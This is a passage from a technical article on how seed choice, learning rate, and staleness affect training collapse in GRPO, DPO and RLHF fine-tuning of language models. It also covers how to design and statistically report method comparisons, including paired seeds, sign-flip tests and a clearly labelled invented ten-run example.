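| 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 533 | 500 | about 1,400 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 640 | 500 | about 1,400 |

At the two lowest rates, the three-seed runs ended before an unstable run would have collapsed, so "stable" means only that they had not collapsed by then. The evidence that those rates are safe for longer comes from one run at each rate.

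Monitoring gives little warning of the collapse. Song and colleagues tracked how closely the direction of each update's gradient matched that of the previous one. Near the boundary, this measure fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only shortly before the collapse.

### Baselines close to the edge

A new method can therefore beat a baseline because the baseline was run at settings where it collapses. *GAC* (2026) proposes a correction for stale updates and reports stable training at a staleness of 32, where plain GRPO "collapses entirely". The correction has an advantage at the settings tested, but Song and colleagues' plain GRPO also avoided collapse at a staleness of 32 once the learning rate was low enough. A full comparison would therefore include plain GRPO at lower rates. The correction might still win, since a method that tolerates higher rates may learn faster.

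*Frontier Learning* (2026) ran such a check on two baselines at six learning rates. The rate it had originally used, 10⁻⁶, was the best or tied for best. Doubling it made training worse and less stable, and at higher rates accuracy collapsed to near zero. Neither baseline exceeded about 35% at any rate, well below the new method, so a poorly chosen learning rate doesn't explain the gain. The check used one seed. It also shows that the baselines were close to failing, and a paper that had used a much higher rate for them could have reported a far larger gain.

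Training settings can determine how methods rank even when no run collapses. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ten ways of training adapters by supervised fine-tuning. When the learning rate was tuned for each method, all ten scored within 0.84 percentage points of each other, though the best rates for two of them differed by a factor of ten. Of the 64 earlier papers it surveyed, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate.

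Preference learning has the same problem. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested several DPO variants, trying four learning rates and at least six values of β for each. After tuning, every variant performed about as well as DPO or worse. Li's comparison of 20 variants, by contrast, had used default settings.

### When seeds disagree near a boundary

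The same experiment can produce both collapses that depend on the settings and collapses that depend on the seed. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) pretrained small language models whose weights were mostly limited to three values, and measured how many facts the models stored. They then continued training healthy models from two seeds at each of nine constant learning rates. The table shows after how many passes through the data each run collapsed.

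| Learning rate | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ (250 passes only) | – | – |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | – | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | – | 470 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 220 | 410 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 260 | 170 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 270 | 290 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 250 | 270 |
| 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ | about 420 | 360 |
| 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ | – | 430 |

At learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, every run collapsed, and the seed affected only the timing. At 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, the edges of the range where runs collapsed, the seed determined whether a run collapsed at all. Unlike in the GRPO experiments, a lower learning rate wasn't always safer, since runs were stable at 4 × 10⁻⁴ but not at 1 × 10⁻⁴.

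If training had stopped at pass 250, the collapses would have looked like occasional bad luck. Collapse had begun in only three runs by then, each at a different learning rate, and the other seed at each of those rates was still healthy. By pass 500, both seeds had collapsed at all three rates. When only some seeds collapse, the others may still collapse with more training.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes a similar boundary in a language model rewarded for agreeing with its other answers. Across several seeds and learning rates, six of seven runs collapsed at an exploration level of 0.14, and none of seven collapsed at 0.18. Within a range of settings, the outcome depended on the seed and the learning rate.

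In other cases, the seed may determine which of two very different outcomes a run reaches. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that 8-billion-parameter agents trained with GRPO either got stuck in a failed state or escaped it and did well. The paper presents the two distinct end states as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from six samples.

### A grid of nine runs

Nine runs are often enough to tell a bad setting from an unlucky seed. A researcher could train with three seeds at each of three learning rates, which would be half the planned rate, the planned rate and double the planned rate. Each run should be at least as long as the final training run, and the researcher should set the collapse threshold beforehand.

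If all three runs collapse at the highest learning rate and the other six succeed, the rate is the likely cause. Fisher's test gives p = 0.012, because three collapses can fall among nine runs in 84 ways and only one puts them all at that rate. If the collapses are scattered across the rates, occasional failure regardless of rate is the more likely explanation, and measuring how often it happens takes many more runs. If the seeds disagree at only one rate and agree at the rates on either side, that rate is probably near a boundary. If doubling the rate halves the time to collapse, the timing follows a pattern like the one in asynchronous GRPO.

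Such a grid can show that the learning rate matters, but three clean runs at a lower rate don't prove that the lower rate is safe. Any extra runs are best done at the rate the researcher plans to use, with at least one lasting about twice the planned length. To compare two methods, the researcher needs a grid for each.

Asynchronous training adds staleness as another setting to vary. *Stale but Stable* (2026) compared runs that shared the same model, data, reward and optimizer. The run with a lag of 8 collapsed, while the run with a lag of 1 stayed stable.

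### What remains unknown for RLHF and DPO

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested staleness with a learned reward model. They trained 410-million-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts, making up to 64 updates on summaries generated by one copy of the model. PPO got worse as staleness rose. Online DPO, in which a reward model ranks the model's own new responses to form preference pairs, was the least affected. But they ran both methods at only one learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the experiment can't show whether a lower rate would have prevented PPO's decline.

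The Llama boundary doesn't apply everywhere. With two updates per copy, the product of staleness and learning rate started at 6 × 10⁻⁶, almost twice the level at which the Llama models collapsed, yet PPO did about as well as with fresh summaries. One possible reason is that the coefficient on the penalty for drifting from the starting model was 50 times larger than in the GRPO runs. Whether RLHF has a similar boundary at a different value is an open question.

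A collapse is also harder to detect in RLHF. Song and colleagues could rely on the training reward because it came from checking answers, but a learned reward can hide a collapse, as in the PPO summarization runs. A grid for RLHF therefore needs an independent measure of quality.

Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so there is no copy to refresh and S has no direct equivalent. A limit on the sum of the learning rates could still exist, but none of these studies tested for one. A DPO grid also has to vary β, because lowering β acts partly like lowering the learning rate. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that the gradient at the start of training is proportional to β.

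Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter model with five seeds per setting and a fixed learning rate. The final KL divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01. At the smallest β, 0.0005, the model barely changed. This follows from the way β scales the updates and is not a sign of instability, though a reader might expect a smaller β to allow more drift. Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent, and the optimizers common in practice partly hide the effect. Runs with nearly identical DPO losses could also differ several-fold in KL divergence, so researchers should compare runs by KL divergence and test scores, not by loss.

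## A DPO gain measured within matched runs, and how to report a comparison

Five seeds can settle a comparison if the effect is large and the runs agree. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a short text from one hidden state that the text had produced inside a language model. They used supervised fine-tuning and then DPO with each of five seeds, and compared each DPO model with the supervised model of the same seed. This paired comparison takes the difference within each pair and then summarizes the differences.

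### Five seeds and five differences

To score a reconstruction, a second model uses it to answer questions without seeing the original text, and a judge model grades the answers from 0 to 1. "Gist" questions are about the main idea, and "detail" questions are about a particular fact.

| Score | Mean gain from DPO | SD of the five gains | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gist | 0.089 | 0.010 | 0.0045 | 0.077 to 0.101 |
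| Detail | 0.070 | 0.009 | 0.0040 | 0.059 to 0.081 |

Both gains are about eight or nine times their SD, so the intervals stay far from zero.

The small SD also means that no DPO run can have collapsed while its supervised partner worked. In any set of five values, none can be more than 4/√5 = 1.79 sample SDs from the mean, so the smallest gist gain was at least 0.089 − 0.018 = 0.071.

The same SD helps interpret comparisons that Zhao and colleagues ran only once. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone gave a gist score of 0.257, which is 0.077 below DPO with the same reward, so the contrast with rejected responses probably matters. Three of their reward formulas scored 0.334, 0.341 and 0.344. Differences that small could easily come from the seed, so ranking the formulas reliably would take more runs. For paired differences, the sample-size formula becomes n ≈ (3.24 × SD ÷ Δ)², so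 a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.010 requires at least 11 pairs if the SD is also 0.010.

The five seeds cover one model, one layer and one round of DPO. The paper's best scores come from four or five rounds, but the extra rounds made the text more repetitive. In one configuration, the share of outputs in which at least half the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% before DPO to 37% after four rounds. The same judge graded the tests and supplied the training rewards, so part of the gain may be specific to that judge. However, its grades correlated well with those of GPT-4.1-mini (0.88).

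### When matching seeds helps

If two methods have SDs σ_A and σ_B between runs, and their scores under the same seed have correlation ρ, the variance of the paired difference is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

If two methods have equal SDs, pairing their runs multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between paired runs. At a correlation of 0.9, ten pairs estimate the difference as precisely as 100 independent runs of each method. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends pairing for this reason, but it overstates the benefit because it adds the SDs of unpaired runs instead of their variances.

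Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, simulated an economy in which a learning algorithm set taxes with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one version, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027, while treating the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018.

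According to Sharma, pairing does no harm when the correlation is zero but does when it is negative. With few runs, though, pairing typically widens the interval even at zero correlation, because three pairs leave two degrees of freedom, while two independent groups of three leave four. This raises the interval's multiplier from 2.776 to 4.303. If the SDs are equal, the correlation has to exceed about 0.58 before pairing narrows a typical three-seed interval.

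Across the same three seeds, the results of Li's repaired DPO runs rose and fell with those of IPO, so pairing by seed cuts the SD of their difference from 0.79 to 0.56 points. DPO and SimPO moved in opposite directions, so pairing raises the SD of their difference from 2.3 to 2.9 points. Three pairs are too few to estimate a correlation, and new seeds could reverse either result.

A shared seed number helps only if it controls the same random choices in both arms. Two DPO variants can share a data order and initial adapter weights, but DPO and PPO can share less because PPO also samples responses. Even a shared data order may help little. The SDs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* imply that fixing the order removes only about 14% of the variance in final loss, so the results of two methods that shared only the order would have a correlation of around 0.14. The pairs in Zhao and colleagues'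 experiment share much more, since each DPO model starts from its partner's weights.

Pairing also can't cancel a collapse that affects only one of the two methods. A seed that makes DPO collapse may be harmless to the other method, and the difference for that pair then includes the full effect of the collapse.

### What three pairs can prove

A sign-flip test calculates how often the average difference would be at least as large as the observed one if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Three differences have 2³ = 8 possible sign patterns. Even if the new method does better in all three pairs, the reverse pattern is equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value can't go below 2/8 = 0.25. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) proves the general limit, 2/2ⁿ for n pairs.

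A t-test can give a much smaller p-value from the same three wins. *PolicyLong* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which isn't about preference learning, compares two ways of choosing data to train a model on long texts. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports a small DPO experiment in which one arm trained on prompts on which several reward models disagreed, and the other on random prompts.

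| | Long-text training | DPO on disputed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Three differences | +1.74, +1.45, +1.81 | +0.035, +0.033, +0.002 |
| Mean | 1.67 | 0.023 |
| 95% interval | 1.19 to 2.14 | −0.023 to 0.069 |
| p from a paired t-test | 0.004 | 0.16 |
| p from a sign-flip test | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The t-test distinguishes the two cases because it compares the mean of the differences with their spread. Its p-value of 0.004 assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, which three values can't test. Three clean runs also can't rule out occasional collapses. The gain of 1.67 points is probably real for runs that train normally, since each method's own SD was at most 0.16. Pairing the runs didn't contribute to this result, because the differences have an SD of 0.19, slightly more than the 0.16 expected from independent runs.

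Afrin and Shihab conclude that their experiment neither establishes a benefit nor rules out an important one. They also report a p-value of 0.41 from pooling the evaluation prompts, but treat it as secondary because it is based on the number of prompts, not the number of training runs.

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a stricter rule, which accepts a gain only if a bootstrap interval lies above zero and the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05. In tests on small image and text classifiers with three seeds, the rule accepted none of the gains, while Welch's test gave p = 0.03 and p = 0.003 for two changes to a news classifier. Du presents this caution as a safeguard, but with three pairs the rule would reject even a 50-point gain, so a rejection isn't evidence that a gain is false. Du expects the rule to detect moderate gains with five or more seeds, but the lowest possible p-value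 with five pairs is 0.0625, so the rule needs at least six to accept any gain.

| Pairs | Lowest two-sided sign-flip p | Half-width of the 95% t-interval, in SDs of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.7 |

Even the five DPO gains in the reconstruction study couldn't pass a sign-flip test at 5%, although the t-test gives p < 0.0001. The t-test's assumption matters little for gains that large and consistent. Ten pairs are feasible in small experiments, and *ADPO* (2025) used ten seeds to compare a DPO variant with the standard method.

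### A worked report with ten runs per arm

The following comparison is invented. Researchers test a new variant against DPO, starting every run from the same supervised model, which scores 50.0% on the benchmark. With three seeds, their paper might have printed this table:

| Method | Accuracy, mean ± SD |
|---|---|
| DPO | 55.0 ± 11.8 |
| New method | 62.5 ± 0.4 |

The three-seed comparison appears to show a gain of 7.5 points and a far more stable method. The researchers instead train ten runs per arm. Before training, they write down that a run has collapsed if it ends below the starting model's 50.0%. An asterisk marks the collapsed runs.

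| Seed | DPO | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.1 | 62.9 | +0.8 |
| 200 | 41.3* | 62.2 | +20.9 |
| 300 | 61.5 | 62.3 | +0.8 |
| 400 | 62.6 | 63.1 | +0.5 |
| 500 | 61.8 | 62.0 | +0.2 |
| 600 | 62.4 | 62.8 | +0.4 |
| 700 | 44.7* | 62.6 | +17.9 |
| 800 | 61.2 | 61.9 | +0.7 |
| 900 | 62.0 | 62.7 | +0.7 |
| 1000 | 62.4 | 62.5 | +0.1 |

The three-seed table used the first three rows. Seeds 400, 500 and 600 would have given 62.3 ± 0.4 against 62.6 ± 0.6, a gain of 0.4 points. Of the 120 ways to choose three of these seeds, 64 include at least one collapse, so the size of the published gain would have depended mostly on the choice of seeds.

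The summary gives the results with and without the collapsed runs:

| | DPO | New method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten pairs | 58.2 ± 8.1 | 62.5 ± 0.4 | +4.3 (95% interval −1.4 to 10.0) |
| Eight pairs without a collapse | 62.0 ± 0.5 | 62.5 ± 0.4 | +0.5 (95% interval 0.3 to 0.8) |
| Collapses | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | p = 0.47 (Fisher's test) |
| 95% interval for the collapse rate | 3% to 56% | 0% to 31% | |

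The two collapses account for 3.8 points of the 4.3-point lead. The second row leaves out the pairs for seeds 200 and 700, including the new method's runs, so both arms are averaged over the same seeds. Pairing halves the width of the interval in that row but hardly narrows it in the first row, because the collapses occurred in only one arm.

The p-value also depends on the test. On all ten pairs, the t-test gives p = 0.12 because the two large differences increase the spread more than the mean. The sign-flip test gives p = 0.002 because the new method scored higher under every seed. Researchers therefore need to name the main test before they see the scores. Here the sign-flip result is good evidence that the new method tends to score higher, but it doesn't show by how much. A fair conclusion would be that the new method typically gains about half a point. It may also collapse less often,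 but ten runs per arm don't establish that.

The report also needs to state what the seeds controlled. In this example, each seed sets the order of the preference pairs and the dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) in both arms. The supervised model, the preference data and the test questions stay the same, so the intervals don't cover variation from any of them. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* is a useful precedent because it explains which random choices its seed did not control and lists each seed's score.

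### Restarts, added seeds and tuning

The ten-run report would have been misleading if the researchers had replaced the runs for seeds 200 and 700 with runs on new seeds without saying so, because DPO would have appeared to score about 62.0 and never collapse. Restarting a run is reasonable after a power cut or disk failure, provided the researchers keep the same seed and record what happened. If training stops because the model's numbers overflow, the run counts as a collapse.

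Researchers should add extra seeds to both arms of a comparison. If they add runs only to the arm that disappointed them, only that method gets a second chance. If they repeat only the new method, they don't measure how much the rival's results vary. *RealGuard* (2026) compares three runs of a safety classifier with a single fixed score for a rival, at each of three model sizes, and reports p-values of 0.004 to 0.006. The test treats the rival's score as exact. If the rival's runs vary as much as the new method's, the standard error doubles and the p-values rise to between 0.016 and 0.024. The gains may well be real, but more runs of the new method can't show whether the rival's one score was unlucky.

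Afrin and Shihab specify that the arms of a DPO comparison must match in the number of preference pairs, training steps, generated tokens and queries to the judge. Researchers should also try the same number of settings for each arm, and choose among them using data they won't use for the final test. The comparison then needs fresh seeds, because luck accounts for part of the best tuning run's score. A single collapsed tuning run could also make a good setting look bad. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns against tuning the seed itself.

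Finally, researchers should decide in advance when to stop adding runs. If they test at the 5% level after one-third, two-thirds and all of the planned runs, and stop at the first significant result, the risk of a false positive rises to about 11%. The simplest solution is to fix the number of runs beforehand. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) set a computing budget of seven seeds per configuration before its experiments, though it acknowledges that it did not choose seven for statistical power. *AdaStop* (2023) instead offers a test that lets researchers add runs in stages while keeping the overall error rate at a chosen level, but it currently compares methods on only one task at a time.

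### What to claim from three runs

Three runs can still support a modest claim. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), a study of training algorithms, uses seven paired seeds for its main comparisons and treats three-seed results as evidence of an effect's direction and rough size, without claiming significance from a sign-flip test. In the invented comparison, researchers who had only seeds 400, 500 and 600 could write that the new method scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher under all three and that no run collapsed, but they couldn't claim that it is more reliable.

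A null result from three runs needs the same care. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), which trains models of droplets, notes that three seeds can rule out a large effect but not a small one. For example, if three differences average zero with an SD of two points, the true effect could plausibly be a gain or loss of up to five points.

### More seeds or more models

There is a good argument for spending extra computing time elsewhere. Suppose a method's true gain varies between models with an SD of τ, and single paired differences vary between seeds with an SD of σ. With m models and r pairs of runs on each, the variance of the average gain is

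τ²/m + σ²/(m × r)

For a fixed total of m × r pairs, the second term stays the same and only more models reduce the first. If τ and σ are both two points and the budget is 12 pairs, the standard errors are:

| Design | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|
| 1 model, 12 seeds | 2.1 points |
| 4 models, 3 seeds each | 1.2 points |
| 12 models, 1 seed each | 0.8 points |

In the text-reconstruction study, Zhao and colleagues also applied one round of DPO to six other combinations of models, once each. The overall score, which averages gist and detail, rose by 0.050 to 0.092. These six gains have an SD of 0.018, about twice the SD between seeds. They show that DPO helps across several models, which five more seeds of the original setup couldn't have shown.

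*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that in its full search on control tasks, the choice of settings caused far more variation in scores than the seed did, and concluded that extra seeds can't make up for too little tuning. Scores varied much less among the best settings, so the seed matters relatively more once both methods are well tuned.

Testing more models can also take a lot of compute. Jia and colleagues first tested their data method on a model with 3 billion parameters and 4 billion training tokens, then on one with 7 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, each larger run used about as much as 29 smaller ones. The second model confirmed the gain, but 29 small runs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one collapse if the collapse rate were 10%.

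With one seed per model, researchers also can't tell an unlucky run from a model on which the method fails. In Zhao and colleagues' study, DPO lowered the detail score on Wikipedia texts for one combination of model and layer, and about 13% of the outputs had become repetitive. A second and third seed would help show whether the problem recurs. A sensible compromise is to run one or two seeds on several models, retest any surprising failure with new seeds, and run more seeds on the configuration that people are most likely to use.
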